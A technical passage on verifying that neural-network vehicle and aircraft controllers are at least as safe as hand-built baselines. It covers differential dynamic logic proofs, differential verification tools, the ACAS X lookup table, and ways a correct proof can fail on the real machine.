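Only the network must satisfy the Lipschitz condition. A ReLU network always satisfies it as a function of p and v, because it is continuous and consists of finitely many affine pieces. Writing the network as a function of w introduces a square root, which is not Lipschitz at zero, so the theorem applies while the closing speed stays above some positive bound, however small. By continuity, the result extends to the moment when a car stops closing in. The baseline may switch abruptly between levels of braking, because one can apply the theorem separately to each stretch between switches.

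Some networks, such as the highway networks, also have outputs that jump, because they choose between braking, idling and accelerating. In that case, one can exchange the roles of the two controllers by taking h = −w₁, z = −w₂ and η(r, x) = 2g(x, −r). The Lipschitz condition then applies only to the baseline.

The distance x can replace time as the variable only while the gap is closing. If the baseline never accelerates towards the car in front, so that g ≥ 0, neither does a network that dominates it, so once the network's gap stops closing, it never starts closing again. The network's smallest gap is at least as large as the baseline's, and if the baseline avoids a crash from a given starting state, so does the network, for unlimited time.

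Using ordinary time as the clock would not give this result. The state would then have two components, the gap and its rate of change, and Panja and Platzer show that comparing them one by one requires the function η to be quasimonotone. This means that the rate of change of each component must not fall when another component rises. In their counterexample, h stays at (0, 0) and z starts at (0, −1) and follows z₁' = −z₂, z₂' = 0. Although z starts no higher than h in either component, its first component grows as t and overtakes h's. For the cars, quasimonotonicity would require the controller to brake at least as hard when the gap is larger, but sensible controllers brake less hard. Using distance as the clock avoids this problem because it leaves only one quantity to compare, the squared speed.

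### Checking dominance on a network

As an example of the dominance check, take a baseline that chooses the constant braking that would stop the car with one metre left. At gaps above one metre this is v²/(2(p − 1)), capped at B. At smaller gaps the baseline brakes fully while the gap is closing, and it coasts whenever the gap is opening. With a⁺ for the network's output, a violation of dominance is a solution of

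```
J ∧ (   (v < 0 ∧ a⁺ < B ∧ (p ≤ 1 ∨ 2a⁺(p − 1) < v²))
      ∨ (v ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ < 0) )
```

Multiplying by p − 1 removes the fraction, so every term is a polynomial and Mosaic can decide the query. The same approach works for any baseline whose formula consists of finitely many polynomial pieces.

The one-unit network from earlier brakes at a quarter of the closing speed, so at 10 metres per second it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. With B = 5, the baseline brakes equally hard when the gap is 21 metres, and harder when the gap is smaller. At this closing speed, the network therefore dominates the baseline only when the gap is at least 21 metres. A network trained for comfort would probably fall short in a similar way, because its training doesn't reward matching the baseline in rare, dangerous states.

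### Comparison invariants

Panja and Platzer developed their axioms mainly to show that a system can be kept safe by some control. They call an expression h a comparison invariant if in every state with h ≥ 0 some permitted action achieves

```
L(h) + η(h, t) ≥ 0
```

η must be locally Lipschitz, zero at h = 0, and nondecreasing in h. Therefore, h may shrink while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. With η = 0, this becomes the condition of the differential invariant rule. If η is strictly increasing, h is a control barrier function.

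In the cruise-control example, the controller sets the speed u of the following car directly, and the lead car drives at constant speed vₗ. The expression h is the gap minus a required minimum distance, so L(h) = vₗ − u. With η = λh for a positive constant λ, the condition becomes u ≤ vₗ + λh. The following car may therefore exceed the lead car's speed by at most λh, which shrinks to zero as the gap closes to the required minimum.

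The same inequality can express a comparison with a baseline. Suppose the baseline always drives at this limit, so that h' = −λh. A network that never exceeds the limit satisfies h' ≥ −λh, and by the comparison theorem its gap is always at least as large as the baseline's. For example, if the minimum distance is 10 metres, the initial gap is 50 metres and λ is 0.5 per second, the baseline's gap after two seconds is about 24.7 metres, and the network's is at least that large. The condition on the network, f ≤ vₗ + λh, is linear, so standard verifiers can handle it. The two controllers can be compared at equal times here because the safety of this simpler car depends on a single number.

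Under the standard semantics of dL, the conclusion of their axiom for comparison invariants is that one constant action keeps the system safe for the whole run, but the premise allows a different action in every state. If the action has to cancel an oscillating disturbance, the premise can be true and the conclusion false. The comparison with a network avoids this problem because the network's own action satisfies the inequality in every state, so the comparison theorem applies directly.

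### How sampling breaks the result

Dominance is too weak when controllers decide at intervals, as real ones do. In the earlier example with one-second cycles, the more cautious controller crashed and the less cautious one did not. A single cycle of 0.1 seconds shows the cause. Suppose two cars start at the same gap with slightly different speeds. Both brake at 8 metres per second squared if the closing speed is at least 10 metres per second, and at 2 metres per second squared otherwise.

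| | Closing speed at the start | Braking held for 0.1 s | Closing speed after 0.96 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 10.0 m/s | 8 m/s² | 9.20 m/s |
| Second car | 9.9 m/s | 2 m/s² | 9.70 m/s |

The second car starts slower than the first, but after less than a metre it is half a metre per second faster. Both cars have the same controller, which trivially dominates itself, so dominance cannot guarantee that the slower car stays slower for even one cycle. A cautious network can create this starting condition by braking lightly a moment earlier than the baseline.

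Continuous feedback would prevent the reversal even though the rule has a jump. The first car's speed would drop below 10 at once, and both cars would then brake at 2. With sampling, the first car keeps braking at 8 for the rest of the cycle, even though its speed is already below 10.

### A loop invariant for two cars

A proof for the sampled case needs a relational loop invariant, which is a condition relating the two systems that every control cycle preserves. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) gives such a proof, carried out in KeYmaera X. It compares a system with a copy of itself in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. In each cycle, the two controllers run one after the other, and then both plants evolve together for the same length of time. In one example, the paper proves that false readings from a car's interior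 temperature sensor cannot affect the car's position or speed. The invariant is that the car's position and speed are each the same in both copies.

Equality is too strict for a network and a baseline, since the two are meant to act differently. An order can replace it. With index 1 for the network and index 2 for the baseline, let

```
R ≡ p₁ ≥ p₂ ∧ v₁ ≥ v₂
```

The network's gap is at least as large, and it closes no faster. The proof obligation for one cycle is then

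```
R → [net₁; base₂; c := 0;
     {p₁' = v₁, v₁' = a₁, p₂' = v₂, v₂' = a₂, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}] R
```

This is an ordinary dL formula, and the ordinary loop rule applies to it. The Sync rule is unnecessary because both cars decide at the same times and the proof compares them at the same times.

During a cycle both accelerations are constant, so the difference v₁ − v₂ changes linearly. If it is non-negative at the start and would be non-negative after T seconds, it is non-negative in between, and p₁ − p₂ cannot shrink. The obligation therefore holds if the following query has no solution:

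```
p₁ ≥ p₂ ∧ v₁ ≥ v₂ ∧ v₁ + T·f(p₁, v₁) < v₂ + T·g(p₂, v₂)
```

The query again restricts both states to J and the chosen ranges. If it has no solution, the network's gap is at least as large as the baseline's at every moment, with no time limit. The query correctly rejects the rule from the table. With v₁ = −9.9 and v₂ = −10, the left side of the last inequality is −9.7 and the right side is −9.2.

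The query covers pairs of states, so it has twice as many inputs as the dominance check. Mosaic's worst-case bound has 2^I in its exponent, where I is the number of inputs. Going from two inputs to four raises that term from 4 to 16 and the bound by a factor of about four thousand. Going from five to ten would raise the term from 32 to 1,024. However, each check is easier if the baseline is piecewise linear, because the query is then linear.

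The network does not always have to take part in the larger query. Suppose the network dominates the baseline, and the baseline compared with itself passes the query over pairs. Then for any ordered pair of states,

```
v₁ + T·f(p₁, v₁)  ≥  v₁ + T·g(p₁, v₁)  ≥  v₂ + T·g(p₂, v₂)
```

The first inequality is dominance, and the second is the property of the baseline. The check on the network needs only two inputs. The check over pairs concerns the baseline, a hand-built controller with readable formulas, so an engineer may be able to do it on paper.

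For a rule that depends only on speed, the second check limits the rise in braking to 1/T for each additional metre per second. With T = 0.1, the rise from 2 to 8 must be spread over at least 0.6 metres per second. If the braking grows evenly from 2 at a closing speed of 9.4 to 8 at a closing speed of 10, the second car in the table brakes at 7. After 0.1 seconds both cars close at 9.2 metres per second, which preserves their order.

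The verifier α,β-CROWN could also take the query over pairs. It works on boxes, and the ordered pairs become a box if one writes p₁ = p₂ + d and v₁ = v₂ + e with d and e non-negative. The tool would then have to prove that the following function is positive:

```
e + T·( f(p₂ + d, v₂ + e) − g(p₂, v₂) )
```

It is zero wherever d and e are zero and both controllers brake equally hard, for example when both brake fully, so it cannot be proved strictly positive there. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in a similar situation, but with a tolerance the network's car could become slightly faster in every cycle, and the differences could add up over unlimited time.

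### Baselines that react to the gap

A serious limitation of the invariant R is that it compares the cars at the same time instead of at the same gap. Suppose two cars close at 10 metres per second, the network's at a gap of 60 metres and the baseline's at 12 metres. The baseline brakes fully, so the network would have to brake fully as well to preserve R, although it has plenty of room. Any baseline that brakes harder at smaller gaps causes this problem.

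The two controllers can be compared at the same gap even with sampling, if the network brakes hard enough. Suppose both cars pass the same gap at the same closing speed, perhaps at different times. Each car is then holding an action that its controller chose at most T seconds earlier, in a slightly different state. If the network's held action brakes at least as hard as the baseline's in every such situation, the network's car cannot become the faster one, because its closing speed would first have to equal the baseline's at some gap.

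How far apart the two decisions can lie depends on the cycle time. Let T be 0.1 seconds, let closing speeds be at most 20 metres per second, and let both controllers brake at rates between 0 and 5. During one cycle the gap shrinks by at most 2 metres and the closing speed by at most 0.5 metres per second. It is therefore enough that the following query has no solution:

```
|p₁ − p₂| ≤ 2 ∧ |v₁ − v₂| ≤ 0.5 ∧ f(p₁, v₁) < g(p₂, v₂)
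```

The network must brake at least as hard in each state as the baseline does in any nearby state. This query also has four inputs, and it is linear if the baseline is piecewise linear. As T approaches zero, the set of nearby states shrinks to the state itself, and the condition becomes ordinary dominance.

When decision times varied, the earlier baseline, which coasts above 45 metres and otherwise brakes fully, did not count as being as safe as itself. A network that does the same with a threshold of 47 metres passes the new query. It coasts only when the gap exceeds 47 metres, and it decides again before the gap shrinks to 45, so it always starts braking before the baseline does. This holds for any decision times, even if the two cars decide at different times. However, the network cannot choose to coast at gaps between 45 and 47 metres, which a comfort-oriented design might want to do.

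This argument works informally, but the Sync rule cannot yet express it because the two cars go through their loops at different rates. Kolčák and colleagues suggest that synchronisation could extend to wider classes of programs, and a rule for loops would be the natural next step.

### Plants in which caution backfires

Both arguments for sampled cars depend on a property of the plant: braking harder now never makes a later situation worse. Angeli and Sontag's *Monotone Control Systems* studies systems with this kind of property, mainly for use in biology. A control system is monotone if larger inputs and a larger starting state lead to a larger state at every later time. "Larger" refers to a chosen order on states and inputs, such as the order R on gaps and their rates of change.

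Angeli and Sontag give a test for the usual order, in which one state is above another if every component is at least as large. A system passes if no component's rate of change falls when another component or an input rises, which can be checked without solving the equations. The car passes because p changes at rate v and v changes at rate a. Angeli and Sontag also describe monotonicity using two copies of the system with ordered inputs. The system is monotone exactly if copies that start in order stay in order, which is what R expresses for the two cars.

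For sampled systems, *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines the same property for a single time step. Both copies can have the same disturbance, which for a car would mean that the vehicle in front behaves identically in both runs. The car's state after one cycle, p + vT + aT²/2 and v + aT, grows with p, v and a, so the car also satisfies this definition.

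The choice of order matters, because the plant does not preserve the order that ranks states by the stopping margin 2Bp − v² alone, even when two cars take the same action. *Monotone Systems with Inputs and Outputs* covers orders of this kind, which rank states by an output value. With B = 5, a car with a gap of 50 metres that closes at 20 metres per second has a margin of 100, and so does a car with a gap of 10 metres that is not closing. If both coast, the first loses margin at 200 per second and the second loses none.

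For some plants, no order that ranks each component upwards or downwards works. An aircraft that climbs more steeply gains height but loses airspeed, unless its engines make up for it, and then climbs more slowly later. Suppose one aircraft flying at 100 metres per second avoids an intruder by climbing with a slope of 0.2 for 20 seconds, losing about 2 metres per second of speed every second, until it is flying at 60. Another starts at the same speed but climbs with a slope of 0.05 and still has 90. If a second intruder then appears at the altitude of either aircraft, and the aircraft responds by climbing with a slope of 0.2, the first climbs at 12 metres per second and the other at 18. The steeper climb was more cautious towards the first intruder but left the aircraft less able to escape the second.

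Steering is difficult to compare because the safer direction depends on the situation. If a baseline controller moves one metre to the right to avoid an obstacle on the left, and a network moves two, the network stays farther from that obstacle but hits a second one that begins one and a half metres to the right. A relational invariant for such systems would have to describe which side is safer in each situation, and that description may be as hard to find as a complete control envelope.

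### What has been published

No published proof appears to show that a learned controller is at least as safe as a baseline in a closed loop over unlimited time. In the nearest results, Teuber and colleagues compare a network only with a control envelope, and CESAR's proofs with two copies of a system compare only simple actions.

The loop proof of Xiang and colleagues establishes only equality, but comparing systems lets them prove that an attack does not make a system unsafe even if nobody can prove that the original system was safe. A comparison with a baseline could likewise help when the baseline has a long record of safe operation but no formal proof of safety.

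In *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021) verify properties that relate several runs of a discrete-time system. Their certificates resemble barrier functions, and they give a procedure for finding these certificates when the system is polynomial. A ReLU network is only piecewise polynomial, so the procedure does not apply to it directly. Their two case studies each concern a single system whose starting state varies, and neither compares two controllers.

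Panja and Platzer plan to implement their comparison axioms, the most recent of these developments, in KeYmaera X. For continuous feedback, relational reasoning in dL could then certify a network against a baseline once the network passes the dominance check. Sampled controllers with common decision times need no new rule, since ordinary dL can express the loop with two cars, but a trained network that satisfies the conditions is still missing. The cruise-control benchmark would be a suitable first case. It has a monotone plant and only two inputs, so the query over pairs has four, and N³V already handles networks of the required size.

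## What does a bound on the difference between network and baseline show?

Action dominance fails as soon as the network brakes slightly less than the baseline in a single relevant state. A weaker condition requires only that the two outputs never differ by more than a small number ε:

```
for every input x in X:   |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε
```

Differential verification checks this condition for pairs of neural networks. So far, it has mainly been used to check how far a network's outputs can move when an engineer compresses it by rounding or removing weights. For a controller, a small output difference can imply safety, but only if the baseline has a safety margin and its control loop corrects small deviations. The examples and calculations below without a named source do not come from a publication.

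### Analysing two networks together

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds works badly. For x between −1 and 1, the functions 2.1x and 2x differ by at most 0.1. Their separate ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1 because it ignores the fact that both functions receive the same x.

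ReluDiff instead goes through both networks at once and bounds the difference at every pair of corresponding neurons. Suppose a layer has weights W₁ in one network and W₂ in the other, and receives h₁ and h₂ from the layer before. Then

```
W₂h₂ − W₁h₁ = W₂(h₂ − h₁) + (W₂ − W₁)h₁
```

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second is the difference this layer adds. If the offsets b differ, they add a constant. ReLU never enlarges a difference. Suppose both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, and their inputs differ by at most 0.1. Analyzing the neurons separately shows only that both outputs are between 0 and 1, so they could differ by as much as 1, while analyzing them together shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

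If the final bound exceeds ε, ReluDiff cuts the input region in two and checks each half. It cuts along the input that contributes most to the difference between the networks.

Paulsen and colleagues first compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved the two equal in less than a second. ReluVal, a tool for single networks, timed out after several hours. The researchers then compared 49 networks with copies that stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 conditions, and no other tool proved more than 413. ReluDiff finished one group of 42 conditions on aircraft networks in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal needed more than six hours.

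Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, tightened the bounds in two ways. ReluDiff often replaces an uncertain difference by two constants, whereas NeuroDiff uses sloping planes that keep track of how the difference depends on the inputs. It also gives some neurons their own symbol, so that errors can cancel in later layers. The table shows the bounds for a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers:

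| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On larger networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool VeryDiff, which represents sets of values as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each value is a constant plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. The two networks and their difference share unknowns, so their values vary together. On pruned aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved 150 conditions, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, the best of the other tools. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster. In a separate comparison on aircraft networks, it was typically 43 times faster than NeuroDiff.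 On networks that recognise handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN found more violations than VeryDiff.

### A hand-built baseline as a network

This method works for a hand-built baseline if the baseline can be written as a ReLU network. The rule `min(5, max(0, −0.5v − 0.1p))` from an earlier section needs only two ReLU units. More generally, ReLU units can represent every continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces.

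The two networks also need the same number of layers and neurons, but VeryDiff's method allows layers of different width because one can pad the narrower layer with zeros. One can add a missing layer with the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which passes a value through ReLU units unchanged. A curved baseline, such as one that computes v²/(2(p − 1)), needs an affine approximation, whose error adds to ε.

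This translation makes the comparison possible but not fast. If the trained network's weights are unrelated to the baseline's, the term (W₂ − W₁)h₁ is as large as the values themselves, and analyzing the two networks jointly helps little. Teuber and colleagues expect VeryDiff's advantage to shrink as the weights become more different. An engineer could avoid this by writing the baseline as a network and then training it further, for example to improve comfort. Otherwise, Mosaic or another general verifier can check the difference as a single function.

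### From an output difference to a difference in motion

A small difference in output can lead to a large difference in motion. Suppose both systems start in the same state and react continuously. Let s be the state under the network, r the state under the baseline, and F the right-hand side of the plant's equations. Then

```
s' − r' = [F(s, f(s)) − F(s, g(s))] + [F(s, g(s)) − F(r, g(r))]
```

The first bracket compares the two controllers in the same state. For the car, its size is at most ε, because the controller's output is itself a rate of change. The second bracket compares the baseline with itself in two different states. Suppose its size is at most L times the distance D between those states. Then D grows at a rate of at most ε + L·D, and a standard result called Grönwall's inequality gives

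```
D(t) ≤ (ε/L) · (e^(Lt) − 1)
```

With an output difference ε of 0.1 and a growth rate L of 1, the states can be up to 14.7 apart after 5 seconds and about 2,200 apart after 10. The network affects this bound only through ε. L depends on the plant and the baseline, so an engineer can calculate it without the network's weights.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the baseline always coasts, and the network always accelerates towards the front car at 0.1 metres per second squared. L is 1 for this plant, so the bound after 5 seconds is again 14.7, but the gaps differ by only 1.25 metres and the speeds by 0.5 metres per second. The deviation keeps growing, however. If the car starts 50 metres behind the front car and at the same speed, it keeps that distance under the baseline but crashes after about 32 seconds under the network.

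The bound is much tighter if the baseline's control loop is contracting, meaning that it pulls nearby states together. If the second bracket reduces D at a rate of at least λ·D, then D grows at a rate of at most ε − λ·D and never exceeds ε/λ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the deviation stays below 0.1 forever. Similarly, under sample-and-hold control, if each cycle multiplies the existing deviation by at most ρ < 1 and the output difference adds at most δ, the total deviation never exceeds δ/(1 − ρ).

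### Using the baseline's margin

For example, consider a baseline that steers towards a gap of 30 metres:

```
g(p, v) = 0.04·(30 − p) − 0.4·v
```

If the car starts at a gap of 50 metres with no relative speed, the gap shrinks towards 30 metres and never falls below it. If a network's output always stays within 0.1 of this rule's, the difference Δ between the two gaps follows Δ'' = −0.04Δ − 0.4Δ' + w, where w is the difference in output. Δ never exceeds 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 metres in either direction, so the network's gap never falls below 27.5 metres, however long the car drives.

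The differential check only has to cover the states that the system can reach under the network's control. Here a box with gaps from 27 to 53 metres and relative speeds from −2 to 0.5 metres per second is large enough. The system cannot leave this box, because the network would first have to deviate from the baseline by more than the bound allows.

If the network deviates from the baseline by at most d, we can prove that the network satisfies the original contract by proving a stricter one for the baseline, with p > d in place of p > 0.

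This proves the network safe but not safer than the baseline, because the condition limits the size of the difference but not its direction. A network that always brakes 0.1 less than the baseline settles at a gap of 27.5 metres, and one that always brakes 0.1 more settles at 32.5. The only comparison this supports is that the network's gap is at most 2.5 metres smaller than the baseline's.

### Distances between systems in dL

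Research on sensor attacks has produced a way to express such deviations in dL. The 2021 method of Xiang and colleagues could show only that an attack leaves certain quantities unchanged. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attack reduces safety.

They first define a system's degree of safety, u, as the shortest distance between any state it can reach and any unsafe state. One of their examples is a cooling system that starts at 100 degrees and must not exceed 105. The temperature rises by one degree per minute unless the controller turns on the cooling, which it does above 100 degrees. Since the controller acts at least once a minute, the temperature never exceeds 101, and u is 4. If an attacker can shift the sensor reading by 0.3 degrees, the temperature can reach 101.3, and u falls to 3.7.

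Calculating u directly for the attacked system can be difficult, so the researchers compare it with the original. The forward simulation distance is at most d if, for every state the attacked system can reach, the original can reach some state within d of it. The attacked system then keeps a degree of safety of at least u − d. This step uses only the triangle inequality, so it also applies to a network and a baseline. With the two systems in separate variables and the same starting conditions, the claim is

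```
[(net₁; plant₁)*] ⟨(base₂; plant₂)*⟩ |p₁ − p₂| ≤ d
```

For every run of the network's system, some run of the baseline's system ends with nearly the same gap. The two runs may last different lengths of time, so a network that does the same as the baseline a little later can still be a small distance from it.

In one case study, a car must stop before an obstacle, and an attacker can shift its speed reading by 1 metre per second. The original system stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle, and KeYmaera X verified a forward distance of 1.5 metres, so the attacked car stays at least half a metre away. In another, a tank must hold at least 20 pounds of salt, and the attacker can shift the reading by 3 pounds. The original system never falls below 25 pounds and the proved distance is 3 pounds, so the attacked system keeps at least 22 pounds, 2 more than required. The attack does not actually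 reduce the original 5-pound margin, because the inflow is salty enough to keep the content above 25 pounds whatever the controller does.

Xiang and colleagues also define a backward distance, which compares the starting states from which each system can fail. This is similar to comparing two controllers by their safe starting states.

A network's closeness to its baseline can also be described in terms of sensor error. Suppose the baseline coasts when the gap is above 45 metres and otherwise brakes fully, while the network does the same with a threshold of 45.5 metres. At a gap of 45.2 metres, the baseline coasts and the network brakes, so their outputs differ by 5 metres per second squared and they are far apart by the first measure. But the network acts exactly like a baseline whose distance sensor reads half a metre too low.

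If the network always chooses an action that the baseline would choose for some sensor reading within the permitted error, the network refines the baseline with a faulty sensor. A dL proof that the baseline stays safe despite such errors then applies to the network too. For a sensor error of up to half a metre, the network must brake fully at gaps up to 44.5 metres, coast above 45.5 metres, and do one or the other in between.

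### The ACAS X score table as a baseline

In aircraft collision avoidance, the obvious baseline is the score table that engineers trained the networks to reproduce. For unmanned aircraft, the horizontal table that Julian and colleagues compressed has 120 million grid points, each with scores for five possible advisories. Between grid points, the system uses the scores of the nearest grid point.

Their first network recommended a different advisory from the table at 2.02 percent of the grid points. This is an average, and agreement varies widely between situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks for this task matched the table in only about 57 to 70 percent of the states that require an avoidance manoeuvre, where the advice matters most.

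In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the first network led to near mid-air collisions about 18 percent less often than the table. Julian and colleagues then replaced it with 45 smaller networks, which run faster, and compared them with an updated table in 10 million encounters:

| System | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
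| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| After removing a jump in the training scores | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| After also training with the adjustments made to scores in flight | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The first version was clearly more dangerous than the table. The final version had 21 fewer near collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance if we treat the simulations as independent.

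ReluDiff and VeryDiff compare the aircraft networks only with rounded or pruned copies, so their proofs do not show how closely the networks follow the table. Controllers with close scores can also give different advice. If every score changes by at most 0.05, the best advisory is certain to stay the best only if it leads by more than 0.1.

Teuber and colleagues found that bounding the difference between two networks does not help VeryDiff prove that they always choose the same option. Suppose the first network scores one option above the other by an unknown margin, and the second network's margin can differ from it by up to 0.6. The second network may choose differently if the first network's margin is small, but a margin of more than 0.6 guarantees the same choice.

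They therefore require agreement only where the reference network is confident. If its confidence is at least 90 percent, for example, the top score is at least 2.2 higher than every other score. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 conditions of this kind, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. For collision avoidance, such a result would not cover decisions where the top scores are close.

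Exact agreement with the table is possible because the table is finite. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the network's inputs to a grid that includes the table's points, so that a computer can check every input the network will receive. Christensen and colleagues studied another approach, a safety net that combines a network with a lookup table. The stored entries can replace the network's advice where it is unreliable, but they take up some of the space that compression saved.

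If such a system agrees with the table everywhere, it is exactly as safe as the table. A perfect copy of the original ACAS X, for example, would have repeated its unsafe advice.

A network can improve on the table only by giving different advice. In one encounter simulated by Julian and colleagues, the network warned seven seconds earlier than the table. In another, it advised the opposite turn. Both times the network avoided a near collision that the table did not. A requirement to match the table's advice would have ruled out both improvements. The dL theorem for vertical advice that Prebet and Platzer use allows this kind of difference, since it permits any new advisory that stays safe without a further one, whether or not the table would have given it.

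## What can make a correct proof wrong about the real machine?

A dL theorem is about a hybrid program. KeYmaera X checks the proof, but an engineer has to judge whether the real system behaves like that program. The brakes may be weaker than the equations assume, the model's assumptions may exclude the dangerous runs, the chip rounds its numbers, and the network may receive an estimate of the gap instead of its true value. With any of these, the machine can be unsafe even though the theorem is true. The calculations and arguments below do not come from a publication unless a source is named.

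### A specification and a simulator that disagree

The highway case study came with a written specification and a simulator. Prebet and colleagues based their dL model on the specification and trained their networks in the simulator, and they found that the two differ:

| | Specification | Simulator as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" command | the car slows down unless it has already stopped | the car's target speed drops by 5 m/s |
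| Cars in front | may brake at full power | rarely brake hard |
| The network's own brakes | may deliver less than full power | always deliver full power |
| Motion | continuous | computed in short time steps |

The first difference can reverse the effect of a command. If the car drives at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target only to 15, so the car still speeds up. In their conference slides, Prebet and colleagues add that the command to go faster can make the car brake.

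The safety theorem and the requirement on the network therefore apply only to a car that follows the specification. A car whose network passes the check could still crash in the supplied simulator, because the network's "brake" output might not slow it. The researchers switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands before training their own networks. Users can also misconfigure this setting, which takes a lowest and a highest acceleration. If they enter a list of the intended accelerations instead, the simulator uses only the first two entries as limits.

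The time steps caused the opposite error in the smaller network's simulations, which showed spurious crashes. In 221 simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the theorem rules out. If the simulator uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step, a car braking from 30 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres too far at 10 steps per second, and 0.15 metres too far at 100. The simulator was wrong here, but Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot always assume this, and that there may be no good documentation to show whether the simulator or the theorem is wrong.

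### Detecting a wrong model at run time

A controller monitor checks the chosen action, while a model monitor checks the motion that follows. After each cycle, it tests whether any run of the model leads from the old measured state to the new one. For the cruise control, some time t between 0 and T must satisfy

```
v⁺ = v + at   ∧   p⁺ = p + vt + at²/2
```

Suppose the gap is 45 metres and closes at 20 metres per second. The controller commands full braking at 5 metres per second squared, but worn brakes deliver only 4. After 0.1 seconds the closing speed is 19.6 metres per second and the gap is 43.02 metres. In the model, the closing speed falls to 19.6 metres per second after 0.08 seconds, when the gap is still 43.42 metres. No run of the model fits the measurements, so the monitor raises an alarm.

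The alarm comes too late to prevent a crash, because a car with these brakes needed 50 metres from the start. Preventing it requires a model that allows for weak brakes, such as the highway model, which has a separate value for the car's minimum guaranteed braking.

A strict model monitor can also reject almost all observed motion. Justified Speculative Control shields the network only while the motion fits the model. In early experiments with it, Prebet and colleagues found that the motion disagreed with the model so often that the shield would have been off in most of the state space. They replaced the monitor with a weaker check of whether the current state lies in the invariant. They also had to widen its speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them.

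With the weaker check, the shielded 512-unit network never crashed in 1,000 runs with emergency braking, while the network alone almost always crashed. In ordinary traffic, the shield did not lower the average reward. The theorem does not fully explain these test results, because the weaker check does not establish that the cars move as the model assumes.

How well a model fits also depends on the system it is compared with. In Ishii's Autoware study, at a position tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that satisfied the model's conditions and reached their target fell from 64 percent in the simple simulator to 44 percent in the one with a physics engine. Recorded accelerations occasionally reached 2.5 metres per second squared, although the model allowed at most 1.5. Planning or control failed in 19 of the 163 driving tasks in the simulator with the physics engine, so those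 tasks produced no logs and are not included in the percentages.

### Assumptions that remove the dangerous runs

A model monitor cannot fix a proof whose assumptions rule out the controller's failures. A box formula covers only the runs that pass every test, so a test on the environment can remove exactly the runs in which the controller makes a fatal mistake. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* demonstrates this with a car that must stop before an obstacle.

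In each cycle, the model sets a position for the obstacle. A test then discards the run unless the car can still stop by braking at 3 metres per second squared. The test seems reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of the car. The faulty controller checks only that the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next cycle, even at its maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

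Suppose the car is stationary 1 metre from the obstacle and a cycle lasts one second. At maximum acceleration it would travel exactly 1 metre, so the controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s². After that second, the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 metres per second. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left, so it would hit the real obstacle, which does not move. The test in the model discards that run and keeps only runs in which the obstacle has jumped farther away, so KeYmaera X proves the contract, using the loop invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle.

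The remedy is an additional proof obligation. With o for the obstacle's position and J for the loop invariant, it reads

```
J ∧ o ≤ o⁺  →  ⟨env⟩ o = o⁺
```

In every state of J, the environment must be able to leave the obstacle in place or move it farther away. The weak invariant fails this condition. A stronger invariant, which requires that the car can still stop, satisfies it. The faulty controller does not preserve this stronger invariant, so the proof now fails, as it should. A corrected controller also reserves the stopping distance the car will need after the cycle. In the example, it requires about 1.67 metres before it lets the car accelerate, and KeYmaera X proves it safe with the stronger invariant.

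Assumptions can also make the controller unnecessary. In another of the paper's models, a safety controller supervises ordinary driving software. The model assumes that this software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther than its current braking distance within one cycle. The car then never passes the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. One can detect this by deleting the controller and trying the proof again. If the invariant still holds, the original proof gave no evidence about the controller. Proving that the model has at least one safe run would not reveal either mistake, because both models have many safe runs.

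VerSAILLE takes the invariant and the monitor from the envelope's proof, so it inherits such errors. A network that accelerates too close to the obstacle could then pass the check. Errors on either side of a comparison can cause the same problem. In the loop formula for two cars, a baseline with no permitted action removes every run of both cars, so every network appears as safe as that baseline.

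### Rounding as an opponent

The proofs treat a network's output as an exact real number, but a chip stores weights and intermediate results with limited precision. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) model the resulting error as the work of an opponent, Angel, in a game against Demon. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits. Angel then changes the action by up to a fixed amount δ and also controls the environment. The envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever Angel does.

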